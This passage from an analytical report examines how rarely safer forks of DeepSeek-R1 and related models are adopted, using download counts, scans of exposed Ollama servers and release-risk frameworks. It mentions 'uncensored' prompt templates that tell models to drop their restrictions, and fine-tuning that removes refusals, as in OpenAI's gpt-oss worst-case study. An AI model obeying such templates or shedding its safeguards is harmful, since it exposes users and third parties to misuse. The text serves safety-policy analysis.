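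Defaults therefore probably influence choices, sometimes a great deal, but 27 points is a poor forecast for any new setting. In the earlier worked example, an effect of that size would raise the switching share from 1% to 28%, and the fork would prevent 336 harms a year instead of 12.

### From shoppers to engineers

The studies behind these figures mostly concern choices such as organ donation, pensions and purchases. An engineer choosing a model is in a different position, and some of the differences weaken the effect of defaults.

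Time is one factor in how strongly a default influences a choice. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. Engineers often have weeks to choose a model, and they may have to justify the choice to colleagues. But extra time helps only if they use some of it to compare versions of the same model, and a team can spend a month comparing R1 with Llama and Qwen without checking which version of R1 it is testing.

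Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked at why defaults work. Two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was recommended, was the status quo or was easier to keep. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Both conditions seem common in software, where engineers tend to read a listing in a major cloud catalogue as a sign of approval, and a model becomes the status quo once an application runs on it.

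Surprisingly, the ease of declining a default made no measurable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that the studies hardly varied it, since declining usually meant only ticking a box. They contrast this with Chile, which began to require a notarised statement to opt out of organ donation. Switching models can be as easy as changing one word in a configuration file or as hard as renting enough servers to run a model with 671 billion weights, so I expect ease to matter more for engineers than it did in these studies.

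Default effects were also larger in consumer choices than elsewhere, perhaps because people care less about which product they get than about issues like the environment. A default would just as easily influence an engineer who has no view on refusals, at least until customers complained.

All of this is argument by analogy. Testing engineers directly would require an experiment in which a registry gave some of them the original by default and others the fork. The nearest substitute is data on what people who run their own servers have installed.

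### What scans of self-hosted servers found

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet can reach it, and researchers can list the models it holds. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for three quarters of the data.

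The owners were scattered, but they made similar choices. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, however SentinelLABS counted them. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of servers. MAI-DS-R1 is about fifty times larger, so hardly any of these owners could have run it, but most RealSafe-R1 models would have fitted on their servers.

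At least 201 servers, or about one in 900, used standard "uncensored" prompt templates, which add instructions to each conversation telling the model to drop its restrictions. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only the templates that servers disclosed. The count also leaves out owners who installed an uncensored variant, which needs no special template. Even so, it is consistent with owners mostly using what the registry offers and changing little.

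Xu and colleagues tracked 152,137 server addresses from February 2025 to February 2026, with about 13,000 reachable on an average day. The most common model was smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte model too small for most serious work, so many of these servers were probably tests. The smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was second. None of the ten most common models was a safer fork. But those ten made up only about a third of installed models, and Xu and colleagues counted 26,087 different model names, so some safer forks may be further down the list.

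Xu and colleagues also found that few operators updated old server software. For each of five security fixes, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the servers that lacked it had installed it by the end of the study. The most common version of the Ollama program was 0.1.33, from 2024, which has a known flaw that can let an attacker run code on the server. Someone who doesn't install a free security update is unlikely to look for a safer copy of a model that already works.

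When one fix came out, 61% of the servers whose version was known lacked it, and two months later 41% did. Hardly any owners had upgraded. The share fell mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. If people replace models the way they replace the program that runs them, changing a registry's default would do little for existing installations but could reach a good share of all installations within months. However, some new servers still arrived with old versions, perhaps because people copied outdated instructions.

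These counts depend heavily on the method. In an earlier scan, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used a commercial search engine for internet devices and found 155,423 exposed Ollama servers in April 2025. Daily scans by Xu and colleagues never found more than 16,821 that month. The search engine probably still listed servers that had stopped responding. Only a small fraction of the servers in totals such as 150,000 or 175,000 are online at once.

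### What exposed servers can't show

The scans missed every server behind a firewall or a login, where competent companies keep their models. They also missed servers that use unusual ports or run software the scans didn't cover. Many companies serve models with vLLM, a program built for heavy traffic, but Hou and colleagues found only 6,077 exposed copies of it.

Many owners of exposed servers left an unsafe setting in place or copied one from a tutorial. Ollama's official Docker image, a packaged copy for servers, accepts outside connections when people follow the standard instructions. Scans of exposed servers therefore select for people who don't change settings, which makes defaults appear more influential than they may be among other users. Hospitals and banks that test and update their systems may be more willing to adopt a fork, but the scans can't show whether they have.

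The scans also count addresses rather than people. When a home connection gets a new address, it looks like one server leaving and another arriving, so the scans overstate turnover. A list of installed models, like a download count, doesn't show which models people use.

The scans suggest that few careless owners of small servers would switch to a safer fork, since they mostly run popular original models in standard formats and seldom change anything afterward. They are probably also among the people running models without filters, whom a safer fork would help most.

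### What happened to MAI-DS-R1

MAI-DS-R1 had better distribution than any other safer fork of R1. Microsoft made it, runs the Azure catalogue and owns GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When GitHub (2025) added the fork to GitHub Models, a service for trying out models and calling them from code, it promised better handling of complex questions, more reliability and access to "previously restricted information". The announcement did not mention safety, so a programmer who read it would have had no reason to see the fork as the safer choice.

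The fork also appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to inference providers. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1 (free)* (2025) lists a version that customers could use at no charge. An October 2025 copy of the model's Hugging Face page shows that none of the inference providers connected to the site offered the model, and that four users had asked for a provider to offer it.

| Date | Channel | Event |
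|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2025 | GitHub Models | GitHub adds the fork |
| 21 April 2025 | OpenRouter | OpenRouter lists the fork |
| 12 December 2025 | OpenRouter | The last provider stops serving it |
| 27 February 2026 | Azure | Microsoft retires the fork |
| 30 July 2026 | GitHub Models | GitHub closes the whole service |
| 13 August 2026 | Azure | Planned retirement date of the original DeepSeek-R1 |

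The December date comes from OpenRouter's page for Microsoft's fork, and the closure of GitHub Models from GitHub (2026). In its list of retired models, Microsoft suggested replacing MAI-DS-R1 with "Any DeepSeek model available in the Model catalog". These models included the original R1, which, according to a later Microsoft schedule, was due to stay for more than five months after the fork was removed. For customers who followed Microsoft's suggestion, the default was no longer the fork.

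The harm from this was probably limited, because Azure passes requests to both models through the same content filter unless the customer changes the settings. So people who went back to the original kept that protection by default. Some probably moved to newer DeepSeek models, which may behave better than R1.

Microsoft gives no reason for the retirement in its schedule. By then R1 was more than a year old, and Azure was retiring many models of that age. Low demand may also have contributed. The inference provider FriendliAI, for example, explains in *When is a model deprecated from Model API* that it may drop models with little traffic from its shared service. Under such a rule, a fork with few users can become unavailable to anyone who can't run so large a model themselves.

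Retirement is also one of the few times deployers have to reconsider which model they use, and the host usually recommends a replacement. In August 2026, DigitalOcean told customers who used a distilled R1 model to move to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Google Cloud planned to retire an updated R1 in October and pointed customers to DeepSeek-R1 on self-managed servers. Phoeniqs recommended a Qwen model. None of these hosts recommended a safer fork. FriendliAI notes that switching to a substitute often requires changing only the model name, so retirement would be an especially easy time for a host to move customers to a fork.

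### Who could make a fork the default

The original developer has the most influence over which version people use. If DeepSeek published safer weights under its own name, most of the people who compress, host and build on its models would adopt them without having to make a decision about safety. DeepSeek could also train its next model on the safety examples used to make a fork, which would help everyone who upgrades. A third party can offer DeepSeek its data but can't make the company use it.

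A registry could act without the developer. The mildest step would be to post a notice on the original's page that a safer version exists. Hugging Face tried something like this when it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed far more popular. A registry could instead make the standard name point to the safer version and give the original a longer name. That would probably move many more people, but engineers who have tested an application with one set of weights rely on the name continuing to refer to those weights. Applying the change only to new model releases, with a clear label, would avoid most of this problem.

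Cloud companies and inference providers can list a safer fork first or recommend it when they retire a model. They can reach companies that would never browse Hugging Face, though switching prevents less harm where a filter is already running. Companies that only rent out servers have less influence because they don't choose the models, but they could warn customers who leave a port open. Ten of these companies host about 47% of the exposed Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues observed, weighted by time online.

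A large buyer, such as a health service or a school authority, could require a safer fork in its contracts. Such a requirement would affect fewer people than a registry's decision, but it would reach the applications that opportunists and children use. A big contract would also give an inference provider a reason to keep hosting the fork after other demand fades.

None of this works unless the fork is a good substitute for the original. It has to come in the sizes and compressed formats that people run, and somebody has to keep it up to date. It also has to answer ordinary questions. RealSafe-R1's seven-billion-parameter version is a good size for small servers, but it refuses so often that if a registry made it the default, users would soon learn how to get the original back.

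### The objection about control

Whoever sets the default version of a model also decides what it will and won't discuss for users who don't check which version they're using. This concern is reasonable for R1, because Microsoft trained its fork to answer political questions and Huawei trained its fork to avoid them. A registry that made either fork its standard R1 would be taking a side on Chinese politics in the name of safety, without most users knowing.

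Concentration makes this worse. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which thousands of scattered owners are responsible for the servers while a few laboratories decide what runs on them. A default fork would give one more organisation that power. Also, if many servers ran the same fork, a jailbreak that worked on one would work on the rest.

DeepSeek made choices about content in the original model, just as Microsoft did in its fork, so users get one company's choices without being asked, whichever version is the default. The important questions are whose choices people get and how easily they can find out about them and change them.

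A school authority that picks a fork for its own pupils is much easier to defend than a registry that redirects a model's name to a fork for millions of users without telling them. Schools already choose textbooks for their pupils, and parents know whom to complain to. The registry would have a better case if it kept the original available under a clear name, published what the fork refuses, and accepted only forks that don't change political answers. STAR-1 comes closer to meeting that last condition than the forks from Microsoft and Huawei because its training examples target harmful requests, although people will disagree about which requests are harmful and which are political.

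## What download and usage data show

No public statistic measures what share of users switch from an original model to a safer version. The closest is the number of downloads over the past 30 days, which Hugging Face displays for each model. Known monthly counts for safer forks of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models range from 13 to about 10,200, while the originals had between 171,000 and several million.

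### Forks and originals compared

Hugging Face doesn't display past download counts, so they are available only where someone saved them. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) saved a large set on 11 March 2025 for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, which maps how models on the site derive from one another. Other counts come from stored copies of publishers' pages, such as Perplexity's *R1 1776* and RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* and *RealSafe-R1-14B*, and from stored copies of users' lists, such as Keyven's *R1*. DeepSeek's list, *DeepSeek-R1*, supplies counts from late 2025. Most dates other than 11 March are approximate.

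| Fork | What its makers changed | Fork's monthly downloads | Original's monthly downloads | Fork ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-8B | Safety | 23 (23 April 2025) | 1.32 million (1 March 2025) | 0.002% |
| RealSafe-R1-14B | Safety | 13 (19 April 2025) | 171,000 (late 2025) | 0.008% |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Safety and political answers | 284 (21 April 2025) | 2.75 million (13 March 2025), 1.21 million (late 2025) | 0.01–0.02% |
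| MAI-DS-R1 | Safety and political answers | 10,200 (9 May 2025) | As above | 0.4–0.8% |
| HARC-Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 566 (late July 2026) | 6.12 million (11 March 2025) | 0.01% |
| R1-1776 | Political answers | 40,279 (11 March 2025) | 3.21 million (11 March 2025) | 1.3% |
| R1-1776 | Political answers | 57,030 (26 March 2025) | 2.75 million (13 March 2025) | 2.1% |
| R1-1776, 70B version | Political answers | 9,735 (26 March 2025) | 404,404 (11 March 2025) | 2.4% |
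| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | 70,499 (11 March 2025) | 1.53 million (11 March 2025) | 4.6% |

Only the DeepScaleR row and the first R1-1776 row compare a model with its original using counts from the same day. The HARC comparison is the weakest because its two counts are sixteen months apart.

The RealSafe-R1 download counts cover only the models' first days online. At the same pace, RealSafe-R1-8B would have had about 77 downloads in a month, or roughly one for every 17,000 downloads of the original model.

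The figure of 284 for MAI-DS-R1 comes from a copy of Microsoft's page that also shows four requests for an inference provider. That copy probably dates from 21 April 2025, four days after the release, rather than from October. A list of Microsoft's models shows the fork with 10,200 downloads less than three weeks later, so the 284 is probably an early count and not a sign that interest had almost vanished by October.

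HARC is a family of safety-trained models that Microsoft published in July 2026. After about 24 days, the fork of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 566 downloads and the fork of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 555.

Suppose MAI-DS-R1's switching share equalled its download share of 0.4% to 0.8%. In the earlier invented example, with a million sessions and 2,000 harms a year, a fork with that share would prevent 4 to 10 of those harms.

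### From download share to switching share

The two shares can differ a great deal. As long as the fork is much less popular than the original, they are related roughly as follows:

> **switching share ≈ download share × fraction of the fork's use that replaces the original × (sessions per download of the fork ÷ sessions per download of the original)**

R1-1776's download share on 11 March was 1.3%. If half of its use replaced the original and both models served equally many sessions per download, its switching share was about 0.6%. Still assuming half, if each download of R1-1776 served ten times as many sessions as a download of the original, the switching share was above 6%. Nobody has measured how much of R1-1776's use replaced the original or how many sessions each model served per download.

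Only a small fraction of the use of a fork like R1-1776 might replace use of the original, because people who had rejected DeepSeek-R1 over its political restrictions would otherwise have used another company's model.

### Faults in the counts

Automated requests can account for most of the downloads counted for a popular original model. KoolKatC's *AI Models*, a Hugging Face list, showed 9.24 million monthly downloads for DeepSeek-R1 around 22 July 2026. nmhp16's *Generative-AIs* showed 7.74 million in mid-August, and MD-J1's *Models* showed 777,000 around 9 September. Real use is unlikely to have fallen by 92% in seven weeks. A few automated systems probably started fetching the model repeatedly and then stopped. The download share of a fork with a steady 10,000 downloads a month would have risen from 0.1% in July to 1.3% in September.

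Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to remove much of this noise. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the testing system for vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads a small 2022 model called OPT-125M. The public counts in the table are not filtered in these ways.

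Other faults make counts too low. The data from Horwitz and colleagues show zero downloads for a repackaged version of the video model Wan 2.1, yet Longpre and colleagues rank it among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. Missing information on a model's page can cause such errors. R1-1776's Hugging Face page includes a request for Perplexity to add the name of a software library so that download statistics work. RealAI had named the library on RealSafe-R1's page, so this fault probably doesn't explain that model's low counts.

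Downloads of copies are counted separately from downloads of the original model. On 11 March 2025, a set of quantised copies of DeepSeek-R1 from Unsloth, a company that compresses popular models, had 4.82 million monthly downloads, 1.5 times as many as DeepSeek's own upload. Including these downloads with the original's lowers R1-1776's share from 1.3% to 0.5%. R1-1776 also had quantised copies, but the known counts are small, with 205 downloads for TensorBlock's *r1-1776-GGUF* and 900 for DevQuasar's copy of the 70-billion-weight version.

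No fixed correction would work for every model. *DeepSeek*, a list by another user, Curicat, shows 36,000 downloads for Unsloth's re-upload of the distilled Llama model that RealSafe-R1-8B is based on. That is under 3% of the 1.32 million downloads that Hugging Face showed for DeepSeek's own upload a month earlier.

A single download can also serve many people. The University of Massachusetts keeps a copy of R1-1776's 70-billion-weight version on its Unity computing cluster, according to UMass Unity's *Perplexity AI*. The university downloaded it on 26 February 2025, and researchers with access to the cluster don't need to download their own.

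Download counts also depend on when they are taken. R1-1776 fell from 57,030 monthly downloads in late March 2025 to 8,730 about a month later, according to a stored copy of a user's Hugging Face profile. Hugging Face's review of activity on its site (2026) reports that interest in open models tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Both known counts for MAI-DS-R1 come from its first month, so they can't show whether anyone kept using it.

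### Use through inference providers

Hugging Face download counts miss most use through inference providers, and this gap is probably largest for the biggest models. The published 16-bit weights of MAI-DS-R1 take up about 1,340 gigabytes, roughly twice as much as DeepSeek's own 8-bit release, and few organisations can run a model of that size themselves. Programmers who used MAI-DS-R1 through GitHub did not need to download the weights.

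Most people who used the original DeepSeek-R1 probably didn't download it either, because they could use DeepSeek's own service or one of many other hosts. The fork's share of total use could therefore be higher or lower than its share of downloads.

Traffic data would be a better measure than downloads because they record how much text a model processes. The best-known public source is OpenRouter, which listed both MAI-DS-R1 and Perplexity's fork, *R1 1776*. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided that downloads were more reliable. OpenRouter offers a limited choice of models to a limited group of users, and its figures favour models that other providers don't offer. That bias could overstate the popularity of a fork with few hosts relative to an original that is available almost everywhere.

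Microsoft would know how many customers used the fork through Azure and GitHub. Publishing those figures next to the original model's would be more informative than any download count.

### How popular derivatives are in general

People download modified models in large numbers, so a general reluctance to use them doesn't explain the low counts for safer forks. A Hugging Face post about DeepSeek-R1's first week reported 540,000 downloads for the eight models DeepSeek released and 2.5 million for more than 550 versions made by others. One quantised copy of a distilled model accounted for a million of those 2.5 million downloads.

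Longpre and colleagues examined derivatives across the whole site. They had people check the origins of 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which made up about half of all downloads between 2020 and 2025. They counted a model as derived if it started from another model's weights. Models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of the downloads, those made by continuing another model's pre-training received 16%, and quantised copies received 4%, so derivatives received at least 41% in total.

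This figure overstates the appeal of third-party derivatives, because the original developer publishes many of the most popular ones. Meta makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by post-training its own Llama-3.1-8B. Most people want the version that can hold a conversation, and Meta's Instruct model had 6.1 million monthly downloads in the March 2025 data, compared with 1.3 million for the base model.

Among third parties, repackagers get the most downloads. Quantised models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. For models created in the year to August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community received 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek's 9.6%. Users evidently accept a third party's copy when it lets them run a model that would otherwise not fit on their computer. They may be less willing to accept one whose only advantage is that it refuses more requests.

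### Why safer forks have few downloads

In the data from Horwitz and colleagues, an uncensored variant of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had 597 downloads four days after its upload. The safer RealSafe-R1-14B had 13 after about five days, although it is less than half the size and therefore needs less compute to run. The gap may mean that users don't want more safety, but it may also reflect timing. The uncensored variant came out only two days after QwQ-32B, when many people were looking for versions of it, while RealSafe-R1's originals were almost three months old.

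A closer comparison is a fork of the same 14-billion-weight original called "liberation-unleashed", whose name suggests that its maker removed restrictions. Hugging Face showed 12 monthly downloads for it around 20 April 2025, one fewer than for RealSafe-R1-14B. Such low counts are normal on the site, where about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. RealSafe-R1's counts are therefore weak evidence that people dislike safety.

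Some people who care about safety may also have chosen a closed model instead. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models account for 80% of use. If an organisation pays for a closed model partly because it trusts the developer's safeguards, the download figures for a safer fork won't include it.

Lack of promotion explains more of RealSafe-R1's result. RealAI's Hugging Face account had three followers in April 2025, and the page for its eight-billion-weight model had no likes. That model was one of 68 fine-tuned versions of the same original on the site. R1-1776 had more competition, with 285 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1, but Perplexity already ran a well-known AI search engine. R1-1776 gained more than 2,200 likes in about two months, and visitors could try it on its page.

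Model size is a poor explanation for the gap in downloads. RealSafe-R1-8B runs on modest hardware, and people downloaded its original, which is the same size, more than a million times a month. DeepScaleR, a research model trained on competition mathematics, has only 1.5 billion weights, yet it reached 4.6% of its original's downloads, more than any other fork in the table. Better mathematics is easy to demonstrate with a test score and benefits the person who downloads the model, whereas a safer model often benefits somebody else.

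Size was a bigger obstacle for MAI-DS-R1, but it can't explain why that fork had fewer downloads than Perplexity's R1-1776, which has the same number of weights, also stored at 16 bits each.

Rapid replacement probably hurt the later forks. R1-1776 appeared four weeks after DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 appeared twelve weeks after it. Six weeks after that, DeepSeek released its own update, R1-0528, so users could choose between Microsoft's fork of the January model and a better model from the original developer. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes strong new models arriving every week. The HARC forks came out even later, about two years after Meta released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

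Original models can stay in use long after interest in their forks has faded. DeepSeek-R1 still had 1.21 million monthly downloads in late 2025, compared with 476,000 for R1-0528. The original of RealSafe-R1-8B had 467,000 around May 2026, according to *llms*, a list by the user Apollo148. Some of these downloads are automatic, but others probably come from deployers who chose a model early and kept it. A fork released three months later arrives after those deployers have already chosen. Obscurity and late release are together enough to explain RealSafe-R1's low use, whether or not users wanted more safety.

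### Whether a popular feature would help

A fork's makers could combine safety training with a feature that users already want. Deployers would switch for the feature and get the safety training too, even if they never thought about safety. Microsoft did this with MAI-DS-R1 by adding answers to political questions along with safety training.

R1-1776 gives an idea of how many people such a feature can attract by itself, since Perplexity didn't train the model to refuse harmful requests more often. On Perplexity's own test of Chinese censorship, the 70-billion-weight version's score fell from 80.5 to 0.2, while its mathematics and science scores stayed within half a point of the original's. One user complained that the full-size fork handled complex problems worse than DeepSeek-R1. Each version of R1-1776 got only about 2% as many downloads as its original, despite a well-known publisher,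 an early release and little measured loss of ability.

MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's fork of DeepSeek-R1, removed political restrictions as R1-1776 had, but with added safety. It had about 10,200 downloads 22 days after release, while R1-1776 had 40,279 after 21 days. This difference doesn't show that the added safety deterred users, because R1-1776 had already been available for two months to anyone who wanted DeepSeek-R1 without those restrictions. The publishers also had different audiences, and Microsoft's customers could use MAI-DS-R1 through Azure without adding to the Hugging Face count.

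A comparison of two Microsoft releases points the other way. A little over three weeks after release, MAI-DS-R1 had about 18 times as many downloads as the HARC fork of Llama, which Microsoft advertised only for its safety. The forks had the same publisher and were nearly the same age, so MAI-DS-R1's political answers may have helped. But its base model, DeepSeek-R1, was famous and only three months old when Microsoft modified it, and either fact could account for much of the difference.

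To separate these effects, a publisher could release two forks of the same new model on the same day, with the same safety training and sizes, but give only one the extra feature. Traffic from providers that host both forks and the original would then show which fork drew more use, and how much of that use came from people who had been running the original.

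## How marginal-risk frameworks and laws treat safer forks

A publisher who adds a popular feature to a safer fork also has to consider whether the fork could cause harm itself. Researchers and AI companies have developed frameworks for deciding whether to release a new model's weights, and most rely on marginal risk. When applied to a safer fork, these frameworks can detect added harm, but they don't measure how much harm the fork prevents.

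### The six steps

The best-known framework comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps and adapts a method that computer security experts use to analyse threats. For example, Microsoft could have used the steps before releasing MAI-DS-R1 to judge the risk that criminals would write phishing emails with it.

1. Threat identification: the analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. Here, a small group of fraudsters wants emails that trick office workers into revealing their passwords.
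2. Existing risk: the analyst estimates how much of this misuse happens anyway. Kapoor and colleagues mean the risk without any open models, but Microsoft's decision affects only the fork. The existing risk therefore includes phishing with the original DeepSeek-R1, its uncensored variants and every other available model.
3. Existing defences: these include spam filters, warnings built into operating systems and laws against fraud. They work as well on an email from the fork as on one from the original.
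4. Evidence of marginal risk: the analyst looks for misuse that the release would newly enable or that existing defences could not handle. In Microsoft's test, the fork fulfilled fewer cybercrime requests than the original, and their general abilities were almost equal. The fraudsters would gain nothing by switching.
5. Ease of defending against new risks: defences can adapt, sometimes with the help of open models. In this case there is hardly any new risk to defend against.
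6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analysis assumes that the original stays available, that the extra training added no dangerous ability and that deployers keep their other protections.

The result depends largely on the second step. If the analyst counted only the risk that existed before any open models, they would blame MAI-DS-R1 for everything R1 had already made possible.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They also used it to assess two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in early 2024 for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop. They add that even if future models have robust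 safeguards, "already-released models will continue to be misused." Releasing a safer fork of an image generator would likewise leave the original available for misuse.

### Passing without preventing harm

For a safer fork, marginal risk is

> **marginal risk = expected harm with the fork − expected harm without it**

The harm a fork prevents is its marginal risk with the sign reversed. A fork passes a release framework if its marginal risk is negative, zero or acceptably small. An exact copy of DeepSeek-R1 released under a new name would have a marginal risk close to zero, so it would pass without preventing any harm.

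A fork that reliably refuses harmful requests can still leave the risk of deliberate misuse unchanged, because people who intend harm can keep using the original or an uncensored variant.

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their framework leaves out accidents, the harms that a safer fork has the best chance of preventing. They also acknowledge that the framework can't settle a release decision alone, because it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and ignores the downside of not releasing a model. For a safer fork, that downside is the harm that would continue without it.

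The framework was still a sensible check for Microsoft to run before publishing MAI-DS-R1. But a foundation deciding whether to pay for another fork needs different evidence, mainly about who would switch to it.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Whether a release adds risk also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI had to choose one before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made its own model as dangerous as it could, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. It then trained the model on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The work assumed an attacker with strong technical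 skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It did worse on almost all of the biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was generally more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but the differences were mostly small. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

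OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other three in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues point out that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those three. The true gap was therefore probably smaller, which strengthens OpenAI's case. But that case also depended on other companies having already released capable models.

Wallace and colleagues criticise developers who estimate risk from how often the released model refuses, since an attacker can train those refusals away. If someone maliciously fine-tuned RealSafe-R1 and the model it was made from, both would probably stop refusing and end up with similar abilities. A test that uses malicious fine-tuning would therefore find almost no difference between them, however well RealSafe-R1 behaves for a school that runs it unchanged.

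### Tiers based on other companies' models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a general policy on which baselines to use. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model at the time and with leading closed models. The result determines what DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
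|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without external guardrails, approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

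A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company assigns a separate tier for each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the tier. A model with average general ability could still be in L3 for hacking. Outsiders will find it hard to check a decision because the policy relies on expert judgment, sets no numerical limits, and comes with no commitment from DeepSeek to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

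The policy covers only DeepSeek's own releases. If other publishers applied it to safer forks, a fork of the original R1 would now be in L1, because much stronger open-weight models exist. A fork of today's strongest open-weight model would have the same abilities as that model, so it could be in L2, with a committee review, even though anyone can already download the less safe original.

Chinese reports differ on whether DeepSeek's tiers compare models by ability or by risk. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes the tiers as a comparison of ability, while *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Zhidongxi, 2026) describes L1 as a comparison of risk. DeepSeek evaluates both what a model can do and whether it tends to do it, and safety training mostly changes the tendency. A comparison of risk could therefore put a safer fork in L1 when a comparison of ability would put it in L2.

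The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues bases the scrutiny an open-weight release needs on how it compares with leading closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only simplified ones. RealSafe-R1 would need little scrutiny under this rule because the original model is small and old.

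The same framework then sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, developers can publish the weights in full if the risk is acceptable even from uncensored variants that others might make. Models in the yellow zone need a staged or restricted release. In the red zone, developers suspend the release.

These zones make sense for a new model, since withholding the weights keeps them from attackers, but they work badly for forks. If experts put an already public model in the red zone, a safer fork would belong there too, because someone could train away its refusals and get back roughly the original. Suspending the fork would withhold the safer copy while the dangerous original stayed online. When a public model moves into the red zone, Tse and colleagues recommend shifting the response to hosting sites, deployers and others who handle it. A safer fork could be part of that response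 if its publisher judged it against the original rather than a fixed limit.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of baseline

Kimi K3.1 Pro can look safer or more dangerous depending on the baseline it is compared with. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 as the successor to its open-weight Kimi K3. The company had found that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability kept rising with further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks among the many reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

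Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model supplies. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores in the table.

| Model | Score on the hacking test | Released K3.1 Pro (81.0%) in comparison |
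|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the public predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

K3.1 Pro is safer than the uncut version, which the public never had. Moonshot's precaution doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, which people could already download. An attacker who relied on Moonshot's models therefore gained a great deal from the release, but one who already used V4.1-Flash gained little, if Moonshot's figure for that model is right.

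Moonshot chose a fourth baseline. It aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that baseline, an open-weight model could improve greatly on K3 and still be behind the leading models. In a government evaluation described by TechInformed, K3 failed to take control in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while the most capable comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

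Under DeepSeek's policy, this one test would put K3.1 Pro in L1 for cyberattacks, because V4.1-Flash scored higher. If V4.1-Flash did not exist and K3 were the strongest open-weight model, K3.1 Pro would be in L2 or higher. A competitor's release can therefore lower the scrutiny an unchanged model gets.

K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's own successor to K3, so Moonshot could choose whether to publish the cut version or the uncut one. By publishing only the cut version, it kept the model that was better at hacking off the internet. The maker of a third-party fork doesn't have that choice, because the original model is already public.

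### How a fork could add harm

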